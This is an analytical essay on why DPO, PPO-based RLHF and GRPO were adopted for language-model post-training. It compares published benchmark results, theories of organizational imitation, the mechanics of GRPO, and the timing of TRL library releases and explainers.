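If developers chose on quality, the comparisons available to them should have shown DPO to be at least about as good as PPO. The first comparison, by Rafailov and colleagues, favored DPO. Their film-review test measured the reward each method earned at a given KL divergence from the reference model. DPO earned more than PPO at every level, even when PPO had access to the true reward.

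"Direct Preference Optimization" compared DPO with PPO by using each to train a 6-billion-parameter model to summarize Reddit posts. GPT-4 then compared each model's summaries with ones that people had written, and preferred DPO's 61% of the time and PPO's 57%. On news articles, which neither model had trained on, the figures were 36% and 26%. When people compared the two models' summaries of Reddit posts directly, they preferred DPO's 58% of the time.

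The result of that direct comparison depended on how the researchers worded the prompt to GPT-4. GPT-4 chose DPO's summary 47% of the time when asked only which summary covered the important points better, and 54% when also asked which was more concise. The researchers used the second wording for their main results because it matched human judgments better. A four-point lead is small when rewording the prompt can shift the result by seven points. The results are stronger evidence that DPO roughly matched PPO on these tasks than that it outperformed PPO, but similar quality with half the memory would have been enough for a team on a small budget.

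Xu and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion with their improved version of PPO. With GPT-4 as the judge, PPO's answers won 42% of dialogue comparisons and DPO's won 30%, with the rest ties. On CodeContests, with ten submissions allowed per problem, the model solved 15.2% of the test problems after SFT, 22.4% after PPO and none after DPO. Much of its output after DPO was meaningless. An iterative version of DPO, which collects new answers from the model between rounds of training, reached 3.2%.

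The programming tests favored PPO in one respect, because they gave it a verifiable reward instead of a reward model's estimates. PPO's results also depended on model size. On introductory APPS problems, it did slightly worse than SFT with a 7-billion-parameter model (29.4% against 30.0%) but clearly better with the 34-billion-parameter one. A small team testing PPO only on a small model might therefore have missed its advantage.

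Xu and colleagues also argue that DPO has a flaw in principle. In their example, a prompt has three possible answers, and the reference model gives the first two with a probability of 0.5 each and never gives the third. The preference data has one pair, in which the first answer beats the second. DPO's loss compares only those two answers, so it reaches its minimum once the second has a probability of zero, however the rest is split between the first and third. A model can therefore minimize the loss while giving the first answer 10% of the time and the third, which nobody rated, 90% of the time. PPO cannot produce such a model, because the KL penalty for an answer that the reference model never gives is infinite.

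The example depends on that zero, which Rafailov and colleagues' proof explicitly rules out. But the problem also appeared in a small simulation with eight prompts and eight possible answers, where DPO raised the probability of one unrated answer from 0.11 to 0.23.

Other teams that tried both methods found smaller differences. In November 2023, researchers at Berkeley released Starling, a 7-billion-parameter chat model. Lambert quotes their account in *Do we need RL for RLHF?*, a December 2023 post in his newsletter, Interconnects. They called DPO simpler to implement, but in a preliminary experiment it did not significantly improve on their starting model. PPO and similar methods gave strong results once the team found the right settings, and the model it released was trained with a method related to PPO. The team thought DPO might have failed because the starting model had already been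 through another kind of training on fixed preference data. If so, the result is weak evidence about how DPO performs on an ordinary SFT model.

Starling scored 8.09 out of 10 on MT-Bench, a test of conversation that GPT-4 grades. Lambert notes that it beat every model at the time except GPT-4. Zephyr-Beta, a DPO model of the same size, had scored 7.34, and the 70-billion-parameter Tülu 2 had scored 7.89. The models differed in more than their training algorithm, so the scores do not show that Starling's reinforcement learning was better than DPO. But developers who copied the method behind the highest-scoring small model that winter would not have picked DPO.

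The cleanest comparison from 2024 was a study led by Hamish Ivison, Lambert's colleague at the Allen Institute for AI, which Lambert previewed in his Stanford lecture. With the starting model and preference data held fixed, switching from DPO to PPO improved a 13-billion-parameter model on more of the tests, most of all on AlpacaEval 2, another test of chat. Lambert summed up the experience on one slide as "PPO gets the best model, but we don't know why". A larger reward model helped on hard tasks such as reasoning but worsened some other results.

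In the largest comparison by 2025, *RLHF Algorithms Ranked* (Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues, 2025), PPO again fell short of the best algorithms. The researchers, mostly at Google Research, used more than 30,000 hours of computing time on over 3,500 training runs. They gave each of 17 algorithms the same amount of computing and tried three values for each of three settings, after asking the methods' inventors which settings mattered. The best performers were DPO, its variant IPO, GRPO, the much older REINFORCE algorithm and a method that imitates the best of several answers. The model had only 2 billion parameters, the judge was right about 70% of the time, and the researchers ran DPO on preferences collected during training, which makes it more like reinforcement learning than the version most people use.

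The two studies disagree less than they appear to, because they tested PPO under different conditions. It did best in Xu and colleagues' study, where researchers who had studied it closely worked on it, and fell behind in Spangher and colleagues' study, where every method got the same modest amount of tuning. The second study is closer to the position of an ordinary company, which wants to know how good a model it can get from a fixed budget, while the first is closer to a test of how good each method can be.

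Later results make it even harder to say which method works best. In *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, Li (2026) ran about 240 experiments with the same software and the same family of models. At 1.5 billion parameters, a model trained with a form of GRPO solved 58% of a set of school math problems, compared with 54% for SFT and 49% for DPO. At 7 billion, DPO reached 84% and SFT 76%. Li did not run GRPO at the larger size because it needed twice as many processors per run, and at the smaller size it had taken about six times as long as SFT. On harder math problems of a kind they had not trained on, the 1.5-billion-parameter models from the five main methods scored within 0.6 percentage points of one another.

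*Margin Dynamics for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) shows that the amount of training data can affect how DPO and GRPO compare. With 500 training examples, DPO scored 74% and GRPO 70% on MATH, the harder benchmark. With 7,500 examples, DPO rose to 78% and GRPO fell to 48%. GRPO learns nothing from a prompt when its answers are all right or all wrong, and such prompts became more common during training.

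Measured quality therefore gave developers a reason to consider DPO, but not a stable reason to prefer it. Someone who had read every comparison by mid-2024 would probably have expected slightly better results from PPO. For developers that didn't run their own tests, this explanation therefore depends mostly on cost.

### Meta's choice for Llama 3

Meta ran its own tests. It trained Llama 2 with PPO in 2023, and in its report it praised reinforcement learning for its "cost and time effectiveness". *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes using DPO instead, on models with up to 405 billion parameters. According to the review *LLMs4All* (2025), Meta also explored PPO but found that DPO needed less computation for large models and performed better.

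Meta's choice of DPO over PPO is the best single piece of evidence for the cost and quality view. Meta had the staff to run PPO and had already used it on a released model. It did not need a blog post to learn about DPO or a library to run it. It compared the two methods and gave the reasons the view predicts, lower cost and better measured quality.

"Less compute" can include a good deal of saved engineering effort. For a company that trains its own models from scratch, PPO adds little to total computation, as the InstructGPT figures show. The trouble may have been fitting everything into memory at once. By the arithmetic above, and with all four networks the same size, PPO on a 405-billion-parameter model needs about 14,600 GB, or at least 183 processors with 80 GB each, before any activations. DPO needs about half that. Spreading four very large networks across hundreds of processors is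 also an engineering problem. When Lambert's colleagues used PPO with a 70-billion-parameter policy, they could barely fit it and a second model of the same size on a large cluster of Google's TPU chips.

Meta's finding that DPO performed better also conflicts with Xu and colleagues' results, published three months before the Llama 3 report. Both can be right, because Meta was training a general assistant, while PPO's largest advantage in the academic study was in competitive programming. DPO may also have performed better at Meta because it took less time than PPO, which let the company's engineers do more rounds of training with better data.

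### UltraFeedback and the argument from chance

Meta made its choice after DPO had become popular among open-model developers. Lambert's explanation of how that popularity began, in his December 2023 post, fits neither view neatly. He wrote that DPO's loss function is "not universal magic" and argued that Zephyr-Beta and Tülu 2, the models that made people take DPO seriously, succeeded because of their data and a search for good settings, not because of the algorithm.

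UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset in which GPT-4 judged the answers, came out in October 2023, more than four months after the DPO paper. Within weeks, Hugging Face released Zephyr-Beta, which it had trained from an open 7-billion-parameter model by the French company Mistral, using DPO on UltraFeedback at an unusually low learning rate. Tülu 2 then applied the same approach to a model ten times as large.

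Preference data had been one of the most expensive parts of RLHF, and few academic groups could hire contractors to rank answers, as OpenAI had. UltraFeedback, a dataset rated by GPT-4, was free to everyone. It may also have been more consistent than human data. Interconnects puts human raters' agreement on most chat and reasoning tasks at around 70% and GPT-4's at 80%. One flaw was that some of UltraFeedback's prompts came from TruthfulQA, a common test of truthfulness, so models trained on it had already seen some of the test questions. The Allen Institute later released a version without those prompts.

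The study that Lambert previewed in 2024 isolates the effect of the data. Applying DPO to the 13-billion-parameter Tülu 2 model with an older Anthropic dataset of human preferences produced small improvements in chat, safety and truthfulness. Using UltraFeedback instead produced larger improvements.

In 2023 Lambert wondered whether UltraFeedback was especially suited to DPO. The same study suggests it was not, because training on it with PPO gave even better results. A team with the patience to get PPO working could have used the dataset in October 2023 to release a model at least as good as Zephyr-Beta. If one had, PPO might have become the standard method for open models, at least for a while.

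Lambert wrote that it "seems to have been up to chance" that the models that broke through used DPO, though in the same sentence he also named the UltraFeedback dataset and DPO's simple implementation as factors. An earlier model, StableVicuna, supports his point about chance. Lambert calls it the first open RLHF model and describes it as "ahead of its time". It came out in spring 2023, used PPO in the standard way, and trained on public preference data from before UltraFeedback. If better data had existed then, the first convincing open model might have used PPO, before anyone had heard of DPO.

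But DPO cost less to try, so more teams could try it. Suppose that any one attempt at preference training has a 5% chance of producing a model that gets everyone's attention. Twenty attempts with DPO give a 64% chance of at least one such model, while five attempts with PPO give only 23%. In this invented example, DPO is the likely winner even though each attempt is no more promising than an attempt with PPO. In his lecture, Lambert similarly expected more DPO models than any other kind because DPO is simple to implement and works with existing training software. Chance may have decided which team succeeded and when, but DPO's lower cost made it likely that the team would be using DPO.

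### Separating cost from ease

Some methods are easy to explain but expensive to run. Best-of-N sampling is even easier to explain than DPO. The model writes several answers to each prompt, a reward model scores them, and the user sees the one with the highest score. It needs no reinforcement learning and no derivation. In Rafailov and colleagues' dialogue test, choosing the best of 128 answers worked about as well as DPO. But the developer has to pay for 128 answers for every question, and the researchers called the method impractical for that reason. If ease of explanation were enough, best-of-N sampling would have been a serious rival to DPO in finished products.

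Llama 3 is the reverse case, because Meta could have managed a difficult method but chose a cheaper one. Together, the two cases suggest that being easy to explain was not enough to get a method adopted, and that a company like Meta did not need a method to be easy to explain.

SimPO, a variant of DPO that needs no reference model, is an awkward case for the cost and quality view. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* reports that, for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, SimPO was cheaper than DPO and better on all four benchmarks, including 31.5% against 25.1% on AlpacaEval 2. Developers who followed such numbers should have switched to SimPO. In Li's experiment, however, SimPO was slightly better than DPO at 7 billion parameters but more than ten percentage points worse at 1.5 billion, and none of the other 18 variants beat DPO by a statistically significant margin. With only five runs per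 variant, Li could have missed modest improvements. Even so, developers who stayed with the familiar method did not clearly lose anything.

Ease of use is much harder to separate from cost, because an engineer's time is a cost. *StatLLaMA*, a project to build a language model for statistics, is typical. The team first tried GRPO on its SFT models but gave it up, citing its "instability and complexity" (*StatLLaMA*, 2026). DPO produced the project's most balanced model. An unstable method wastes computing time on failed runs, and a complex one takes longer to debug. Such a method also gives worse results if the team runs out of time before finding the right settings. The same difficulty therefore raises cost, lowers quality and makes the method harder to use, and the team probably couldn't say clearly which of the three decided the matter.

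Software can make a method easier to use and improve its measured results. In Xu and colleagues' experiment, advantage normalization alone raised PPO's score on introductory programming problems from 18.0% to 38.1%. If a library turns it on by default, users don't have to discover it themselves, and PPO looks like a better algorithm in their tests even though the idea behind it hasn't changed.

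## The view that practitioners copied the leading labs

On the view that practitioners copied the leading labs, engineers decide a technique is worth learning because a widely discussed model used it, and only then look for a tutorial. The fame of DeepSeek-R1, which used GRPO, might explain why the StatLLaMA team tried GRPO before DPO, even though DPO was simpler and cheaper.

Each of the three techniques was used in a well-known model. ChatGPT drew attention to RLHF, Llama 3 showed that a large company trusted DPO with its best model, and DeepSeek-R1 made GRPO famous. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025), a paper on training models to reason, says in passing that GRPO "has become popular due to its efficiency and the success of DeepSeek-R1". This explanation combines the cost view and the imitation view without ranking them.

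GRPO is the strongest case for imitation. DeepSeek had published the algorithm nearly a year before R1, with the same formula and memory savings, so efficiency alone can't explain why interest would rise after R1. DPO is the weakest case, because open-model developers adopted it before Llama 3. Meta's choice of DPO may have kept it in use or made it more attractive to companies that ignore small research models, but it didn't start the trend. A supporter of the imitation view could reply that people were copying Zephyr-Beta, but that stretches the idea of a leading lab to include a small team at Hugging Face.

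### Why organizations copy one another

In *The iron cage revisited* (2000, first published in 1983), the sociologists DiMaggio and Powell asked why organizations in the same field become so alike. They described three processes. The first is coercive, where governments or powerful partners impose the same rules on everyone. The second is normative, where people with the same professional training bring the same methods to different employers. The third is mimetic, where an organization that is unsure what works copies one that looks successful. DiMaggio and Powell expected more copying where goals are ambiguous and the technology is poorly understood.

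Preference training in 2023 and 2024 met both conditions. Developers did not agree on what "aligned" meant, and careful comparisons of PPO and DPO gave opposite results.

In a 2023 lecture also called *The Iron Cage Revisited*, Powell condensed the argument to 75 words and made its limits clearer. Where competition is fierce and rewards performance, organizations become alike because poor performers don't survive. Imitation matters more where competition is weaker and success is ambiguous or hard to predict. Powell's summary accommodates most of the rival explanations of how alignment techniques spread. Competition corresponds to the cost and quality view, and ambiguous success to the imitation view. Courses and explainers belong with professional training, since engineers who took the same course may bring the same method to different companies. The fact that many companies use DPO is therefore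 not enough to show which process was at work.

Powell, one of the best-known theorists of imitation, also attributed the spread of the 1983 paper, with nearly 68,000 citations by Google Scholar's count, partly to its catchy title and simple argument. If he and DiMaggio had dealt with all the complexities, he said, "no one would have read it". His explanation is close to the ease view.

*Modes of Interorganizational Imitation* (Haunschild, 1996) later distinguished three kinds of copying in how companies chose investment banks to advise them on 539 acquisitions between 1988 and 1993. Companies copied choices that were common, choices made by companies with certain traits, and choices that seemed to have worked out well. Under uncertainty, they were more likely to copy common choices and to copy companies with some of those traits. Uncertainty did not increase the copying of choices that seemed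 to have worked out well, which occurred only when the results were highly visible.

By 2024 a developer could have picked DPO just because it was common, or because a company as large as Meta used it. GRPO looks more like the copying of a success, since R1's results were highly visible. DiMaggio and Powell's argument from uncertainty therefore fits DPO better than GRPO, especially since people may disagree about which of two chat answers is better but not about whether a sum is right.

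*Decomposing Uncertainty and Its Effects on Imitation in Firm Exit Decisions* found that, contrary to the usual belief, not every type of uncertainty increases imitation. It used 29 years of data on exits by private venture capital firms, which showed that the firms did learn from watching one another.

Tingling and Parent apply DiMaggio and Powell's theory to companies choosing technology, and argue that mimicry can override a company's own evaluation. Mimicry evidently did not override evaluation at Meta, which tried both PPO and DPO for Llama 3. Copying can also lead to a good choice, so evidence that a company copied DeepSeek in adopting GRPO would not show that GRPO was wrong for it. Abrahamson (1991), in *Managerial Fads and Fashions*, argued that processes that spread efficient innovations may coexist with those that spread inefficient ones.

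### How GRPO works

*DeepSeekMath* gives one reason why PPO's value model can be hard to train. The reward model typically scores only the finished answer, while the value model must estimate the expected reward at every token (a word or piece of a word). Instead of using a value model, GRPO has the language model answer the same question several times and uses the average score as the expected reward.

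Suppose the prompt is "What is 17 × 24?" and the model writes a group of four answers, ending in 408, 398, 418 and 384. A simple check gives the right answer, 408, a reward of 1 and the others 0. GRPO then turns each reward $r_i$ into an advantage $A_i$:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Here $G$ is the number of answers in the group, and std is the standard deviation, which measures how spread out the rewards are. The mean reward is 0.25. Subtracting it leaves 0.75 for the right answer and −0.25 for each wrong one. The standard deviation is 0.433, and dividing by it gives advantages of about +1.73 for the right answer and −0.58 for each of the other three. Some software uses a slightly different formula for the standard deviation, which gives +1.5 and −0.5.

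If three of the four answers had been right, each right answer would have had an advantage of only +0.58, and the wrong one −1.73. A right answer therefore counts for more on a question the model usually gets wrong. In a group of 16 with one right answer, that answer's advantage would be +3.87. *Reasoning Curriculum* used a variant of GRPO called DAPO, which filters out groups whose answers are all right or all wrong, because every advantage in them is zero.

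The last step updates the model's weights to increase

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} \min\big(\rho_i A_i,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_i,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\, A_i\big) \;-\; \beta\, \mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big], \qquad \rho_i = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(y_i \mid x)}$$

averaged over prompts. The model as it stood when it wrote the answers is $\pi_{\mathrm{old}}$, so $\rho_i$ measures how much more probable answer $y_i$ has become since then. It starts at 1. The clip function holds it between $1-\varepsilon$ and $1+\varepsilon$, a limit that GRPO takes from PPO. With $\varepsilon$ at 0.2, making the right answer more than 1.2 times as probable earns nothing extra, and neither does pushing a wrong answer below 0.8 times its old probability. The KL penalty is the familiar one from RLHF, except that GRPO subtracts it here and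 not from each answer's reward.

In *DeepSeekMath*, the update works token by token, but scoring an answer as a whole gives every token in it the same advantage. If the answer 408 included a pointless or mistaken step, training would make that step more likely too. DeepSeek also experimented with scoring each step separately, but for R1's reasoning tasks it used only rules that checked the final result and the format.

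GRPO saves memory but requires the model to generate more text. In 2024, DeepSeek sampled 64 answers per question. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that, for R1, the company sampled 16 answers to each of 32 questions at every training step, and each answer could run to 32,768 tokens.

The same arithmetic works with a reward model. If four answers to the moon prompt scored 3, 2, 2 and 1, their advantages would be +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. DeepSeek also used GRPO with reward models. Near the end of R1's training, it added one for helpfulness, trained on 66,000 preference pairs, and one for safety, trained on 106,000 prompts with answers labeled safe or unsafe.

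### How much of R1's success was due to GRPO

In 2024, GRPO raised the score of DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter math model on the MATH benchmark from 46.8% to 51.7%, a useful but modest gain. R1-Zero, an experimental version of R1 that DeepSeek trained with GRPO and no SFT, improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 AIME, a difficult American math competition.

The tests are different, so the gains aren't directly comparable. The algorithm was nearly the same, but R1-Zero started from a far larger model, could write answers at least 32 times as long, and learned from rule-based checks instead of a trained reward model. An engineer who heard that R1 used GRPO could easily credit the algorithm with gains that came from these other changes. Imitation has this weakness in general, because a successful product shows that the whole recipe worked but not which parts were necessary.

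DeepSeek also used SFT to train several small models on R1's answers, a method called distillation. According to Hugging Face's *Paper Index*, a guide to the papers behind TRL's methods, this worked better for small models than reinforcement learning from scratch. A small team that wanted a small model to reason like R1 could therefore follow DeepSeek's example without using GRPO.

### Famous models in documentation and explainers

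As of August 2026, the project page for Hugging Face's *TRL* gives each main method a short introduction and about ten lines of code. It introduces DPO as the "popular" algorithm behind Llama 3 "and many other models". For GRPO, it mentions DeepSeek's R1 and lower memory use than PPO. For Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO), which learns from single answers marked good or bad, it names no famous model and describes only the data the method needs.

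KTO's example is as short as DPO's, so if DPO has more users, the amount of code isn't the reason. PPO is famous as the algorithm behind ChatGPT, but it has no example on the page and comes up only as the method that uses more memory than GRPO. That is easier to explain by PPO's memory use than by imitation of the leading labs.

In the *Paper Index*, the sample code for *DeepSeekMath*, the 2024 paper that introduced GRPO, even uses R1's settings. A comment there states that the paper doesn't specify its own, but it does, including 64 answers per question and a $\beta$ of 0.04. The sample code has 16 answers and a $\beta$ of 0.001, so a user trying to reproduce the paper would apply a fortieth of the original penalty.

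The guide's R1 example also departs from DeepSeek's paper. It sets a learning rate of 0.00004, about 13 times DeepSeek's, and cites a recipe from Open-R1, Hugging Face's attempt to reproduce the model. Open-R1's instructions use that rate for SFT. A smaller model may well need a different learning rate from R1, but a user who follows the example believing it matches DeepSeek's method would partly be using Hugging Face's settings.

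Explainers used R1 similarly. Schmid (2025), in *Bite*, promised to explain how DeepSeek trained R1, and taught GRPO in four steps. Diehl, in *Training with GRPOTrainer*, opened with "DeepSeek's impressive new reasoning model" and credited GRPO with the model's self-checking. However, his code trains on Reddit summaries, and his sample reward favors length, varied sentences and punctuation. A reader who ran it would learn to use the library but would not get a model anything like R1.

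*Management fashion* (Abrahamson, 1996) describes how consultants, gurus, business media and business schools spread new management techniques. They compete to sense what managers are starting to want and then present a technique as the forefront of progress, rather than simply forcing techniques on gullible managers. If writers about machine learning behave similarly, many of them wrote about GRPO because R1 had already made readers curious. The number of GRPO explainers would then be partly a result of R1's fame, and poor evidence that explainers caused adoption.

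### What labs disclose

The main objection to the imitation view is that outsiders can't copy methods they can't see. OpenAI's o1 was a famous reasoning model months before R1, but OpenAI didn't publish its algorithm, so outsiders had to guess. Two popular guesses were a search through many possible lines of reasoning and a reward model that scores each step. DeepSeek used neither for R1, which Schmid listed among the model's surprises. R1 performed about as well as o1, and people copied the formula that came with it.

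ChatGPT also fits this pattern. OpenAI published no full paper on its training, so people who wanted to reproduce it worked from the InstructGPT paper and explainers of it. Meta described its use of DPO in a long report on Llama 3. In all three cases, outsiders could read about the method that spread. The current models from OpenAI and Anthropic are at least as famous, but neither company names an algorithm that anyone could copy.

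Publication still left imitators with a lot of work. Hugging Face announced its reproduction, *Open-R1*, in January 2025 and pointed out that DeepSeek had released no training code. Outsiders didn't know how DeepSeek had put together its reasoning data, or which settings would work best for models of other sizes and families. DeepSeek has since revised its paper. Schmid's summary gives R1-Zero's AIME score as 71.0%, while the current version gives 77.9%. The current version also lists the learning rate, batch size and other settings, so early imitators may have had less information than readers do now.

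The code page for Hugging Face's *Open R1* describes the project's aim as building "the missing pieces" of R1's training. Hugging Face planned to distill R1 into small models, then reproduce R1-Zero's reinforcement learning, and finally run the full sequence of stages. The latest milestone on the page, from May 2025, is finishing the distillation step. Hugging Face collected 350,000 of R1's solutions and used SFT to train a 7-billion-parameter model on them. The model scored 52.7% on AIME, compared with 51.3% for DeepSeek's own distilled model.

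Even well-staffed imitators had therefore completed only the part that used SFT. Hugging Face did provide a GRPO script that runs on TRL. The practical way for a small company to follow DeepSeek was to use Hugging Face's software. A company like Alibaba, with its own training code and engineers, needed only the formula.

This reply still gives explainers and libraries a role, but a different one from the ease view. R1 could have made people want GRPO, while Hugging Face determined how many could use it and which version they got. Tutorials would then have widened adoption without affecting which technique people chose.

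### How to tell imitation from the influence of explainers

People quickly write tutorials about a famous model, so counting tutorials or mentions of the model won't distinguish between the two views. Techniques that had either a famous model or tutorials, but not both, would provide more useful evidence.

One such technique would have clear explainers and good library support but no famous model, like KTO on TRL's project page. If companies adopted it about as often as DPO, at similar cost and quality, a famous model would seem unnecessary for adoption. Another would have a famous model and a published formula but no explainers or library support. If small companies wrote their own code for it, explainers would seem unnecessary. If only large developers used it, explainers and libraries would seem to matter for everyone else.

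GRPO is close to a test of this kind because its formula was public well before R1. If tutorials and library support were also available before R1 but few developers used GRPO, R1 would be the likely reason it later spread. If library support arrived only with R1, it is much harder to separate the influence of the two.

Training settings could also show where a developer learned a method. Diehl's tutorial gives 0.04 as TRL's default for $\beta$ at the time, while DeepSeek used 0.001 for R1. A developer who cites R1 but trains with 0.04 probably took the idea from DeepSeek and the method from the library. This inference is possible only for developers who publish their settings, and most companies that fine-tune models for their own use don't.

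Some developers who do publish them followed neither source. *Reasoning Curriculum* credited R1's success for GRPO's popularity but dropped the KL penalty to encourage the model to explore. Several later variants in Hugging Face's *Paper Index*, including DAPO, also set $\beta$ to zero. R1 may have led these researchers to use GRPO, but they did not copy its training recipe.

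## Whether explainers and library support came before adoption or after

A tutorial can only cause adoption that comes after it. If explainers and libraries drove adoption, they should have been available for each technique before many developers used it. If developers copied famous models, a famous model that used the technique should have come first, with tutorials and library code soon after. If developers chose techniques for their cost and quality, we can't firmly predict the order, because a good method can attract developers, library maintainers and tutorial writers at about the same time.

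### Dates for the three techniques

The day numbers in this table count from the date of the paper in the first row.

| Event | RLHF with PPO | DPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper | 18 September 2019 | 29 May 2023 | 5 February 2024 |
| First TRL release with the method | 30 March 2020 (day 194) | 2 August 2023 (day 65) | 29 January 2025 (day 359) |
| Early explainer | 9 December 2022 (day 1,178) | 30 August 2023 (day 93) | January 2025 |
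| First prominent model | ChatGPT, 30 November 2022 (day 1,169) | Zephyr-Beta, 25 October 2023 (day 149) | DeepSeek-R1, 20 January 2025 (day 350) |
| Early university lecture | 2023 | 2024 | no firm date |
| Later use by a large developer | Llama 2, 2023 | Llama 3, 2024 | Qwen 3, 2025 |

The TRL dates come from the release history on the library's package page, *trl 1.0.0* (von Werra, 2026). The explainers are early, but there may be earlier ones. Which model counts as the first prominent one is a matter of judgment.

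For RLHF, this section counts time from a 2019 OpenAI paper by Daniel Ziegler and colleagues, which used PPO to train language models on human preferences. Christiano's paper on training agents on human preferences came out 828 days earlier.

### RLHF: a library 975 days before ChatGPT

TRL was first released about two years and eight months before ChatGPT, with PPO code that largely followed the 2019 paper. As of the July 2020 release, TRL worked only with GPT-2, and its main example trained GPT-2 to write positive film reviews, according to the release's PyPI page, *Welcome to Transformer Reinforcement Learning (trl)*. The release included notebooks covering each part of the code. *An Example of Transformer Reinforcement Learning*, a Weights & Biases tutorial from when TRL offered only PPO, covers the same experiment.

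PPO was also well documented. Hugging Face wrote in December 2022 that there were "tons of guides on how it works" and that its relative maturity had made it a good choice for RLHF. Teaching material may therefore have encouraged the use of PPO before anyone wrote a popular explainer of RLHF. This material is unlikely to have mattered much at OpenAI, where PPO's lead author worked.

TRL had four releases before ChatGPT came out and 22 in 2023 alone. The InstructGPT paper of March 2022 had no comparable effect. TRL had one release that May, and the next came 255 days later, 56 days after ChatGPT. Release counts measure work on a library rather than use of it, but they suggest that ChatGPT, rather than the published method, made TRL a priority.

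Hugging Face published its explainer nine days after ChatGPT's release. The explainer presented ChatGPT as RLHF's most recent success and quoted ChatGPT's explanation of the technique. Four days later, Hugging Face hosted a lecture on the same material, listed in Interconnects' *RLHF learning resources in 2024* as "Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: From Zero to chatGPT". University teaching came next. Yang's *Learning from Human Feedback*, a set of slides for a Stanford course, credits both the explainer and a 2023 lecture from CS224N, another Stanford course.

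None of this material can explain why frontier labs adopted RLHF. The Hugging Face explainer described what these labs had already done, and its reading list includes OpenAI's work on summarization (2020) and a web-browsing model (2021), and papers on assistants from Anthropic and DeepMind (both 2022).

For everyone else, the dates show that a working library was not enough to make RLHF popular. But TRL in 2020 was a weak test of whether ease of use drives adoption. GPT-2 was too small to make a useful assistant, and even in December 2022 Hugging Face knew of only one large preference dataset for a general language model, released by Anthropic. Meta's first LLaMA models gave outsiders much better starting points in early 2023. Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023), in *Zephyr*, credit LLaMA with opening the way to a wide range of research on fine-tuning. A developer who ignored TRL in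 2021 but used it in 2023 might have been responding to ChatGPT's fame, better open models or both.

### DPO: library support before the first success

DPO's dates best fit the view that ease of use drove adoption. TRL added DPO in version 0.5.0, 65 days after the paper (*v0.5.0 DPOTrainer and multiple bug fixes on PPOTrainer and SFTTrainer*). Argilla and MantisNLP, two companies that work on language data and models, then published an explainer, *RLHF and alternatives* (2023), 28 days after that release. The Zephyr paper came out 56 days after the explainer.

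Tunstall and colleagues also used TRL to train Zephyr-Beta. A training run typically took two to four hours on 16 A100 GPUs. The team released its code, data and tutorials with the model, so readers impressed by Zephyr-Beta could start from its training recipe immediately.

Developers did not need TRL support to release a DPO model. Anima33B-DPO-Belle-1k, a 33-billion-parameter model, was on Hugging Face's model-sharing site, the Hub, by 2 July 2023, a month before TRL 0.5.0 and at most 34 days after the DPO paper. Its developer must have used other code or an unreleased version of TRL. The model attracted little attention, and the version that users could run directly had four recent downloads when Hugging Face listed it in May 2024.

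The ease view also assumes that TRL's DPO support and Zephyr-Beta were separate events, and that the first made the second possible. But they were largely the work of the same people. Seven of the nine people listed as authors on TRL's package page also signed the Zephyr paper. A team that could write TRL's DPO code could have trained a DPO model without first putting that code in a public library. They may have added DPO to TRL because they already wanted to use it, in which case their interest in DPO partly led to the early library support.

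Other factors could also have contributed to adoption during the 84 days between TRL 0.5.0 and the Zephyr paper. Developers were still looking for settings that worked, and UltraFeedback, the dataset used to train Zephyr-Beta, didn't come out until October.

Developers could also have copied a successful PPO model that autumn. PPO had been in TRL for more than three years, and Xwin-LM, a family of open models trained with PPO on AI feedback, appeared around the same time as Zephyr-Beta. In results that Tunstall and colleagues collected, the 70-billion-parameter Xwin-LM won 95.6% of comparisons on the chat benchmark AlpacaEval, slightly more than GPT-4. Zephyr-Beta, with 7 billion parameters, won 90.6% and beat the Xwin-LM model of the same size. Zephyr-Beta was therefore the better example for anyone with a small budget.

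More teaching material followed Zephyr-Beta. *RLHF in 2024 with DPO & Hugging Face* (2024), a tutorial on using TRL with a single processor, came out 90 days after the Zephyr paper. Lambert gave his guest lecture at Stanford later that year. The tutorial and lecture could have helped DPO spread further, but they came too late to explain why it first succeeded.

### GRPO: library support nine days after R1

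The first TRL release to support GRPO came out almost a year after DeepSeek published the algorithm on 5 February 2024. DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, and TRL 0.14.0 added GRPO nine days later. The code was in TRL's main development branch by 22 January, so users willing to install TRL from source had to wait only about two days after R1's release.

Hugging Face had probably begun work on GRPO before R1's release, although the dates above, taken alone, suggest that it added GRPO in response to R1. Hugging Face's *trl metrics*, a dataset of comments from TRL's development site, shows that a proposed change to the library, number 2565, existed by 13 January, a week before the release. On 15 January a TRL developer with the username qgallouedec commented on it at length about the GRPO formula, so this was probably the proposal that added GRPO.

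In the comment, the developer quotes *DeepSeekMath*, not R1, and puzzles over its objective. DeepSeek updates the model only once for each batch of answers, so every probability ratio is 1 at the update. The advantages in a group sum to zero, as in the example with one right answer at +1.73 and three wrong ones at −0.58. The reward part of the objective is therefore zero, and the developer concludes that GRPO only minimizes the KL penalty.

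That conclusion is wrong, because training follows the objective's slope, not its value. Raising the probability of the right answer and lowering that of the wrong ones increases the objective even when it starts at zero. But the comment shows that library support involves turning a paper into working code and resolving problems like this so that users don't need to.

R1 therefore probably did not cause Hugging Face to start work on GRPO, though it may have led the company to finish sooner. The timing of explainers is harder to establish. Schmid's explainer of R1 is dated before the model's release, so its date can't be used to measure a lag of a few days. Hugging Face described R1's training when it announced Open-R1 later in January.

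R1 and library support for GRPO arrived within nine days of each other, so either could have caused any growth in GRPO's use in early 2025. Imitation of R1 is still the better explanation, because a new option in TRL rarely attracts much attention by itself. But the dates don't show that companies without their own training software would have adopted GRPO if TRL had not supported it.

### Models tagged "dpo"

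These dates mark only beginnings, so testing the rival views also requires knowing how many developers used each technique, and when. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls GRPO "the dominant choice for reasoning model training". *WildTrace* (2026), a paper on detecting training data, lists SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning as the typical stages of post-training and calls GRPO widely used. Neither gives a count.

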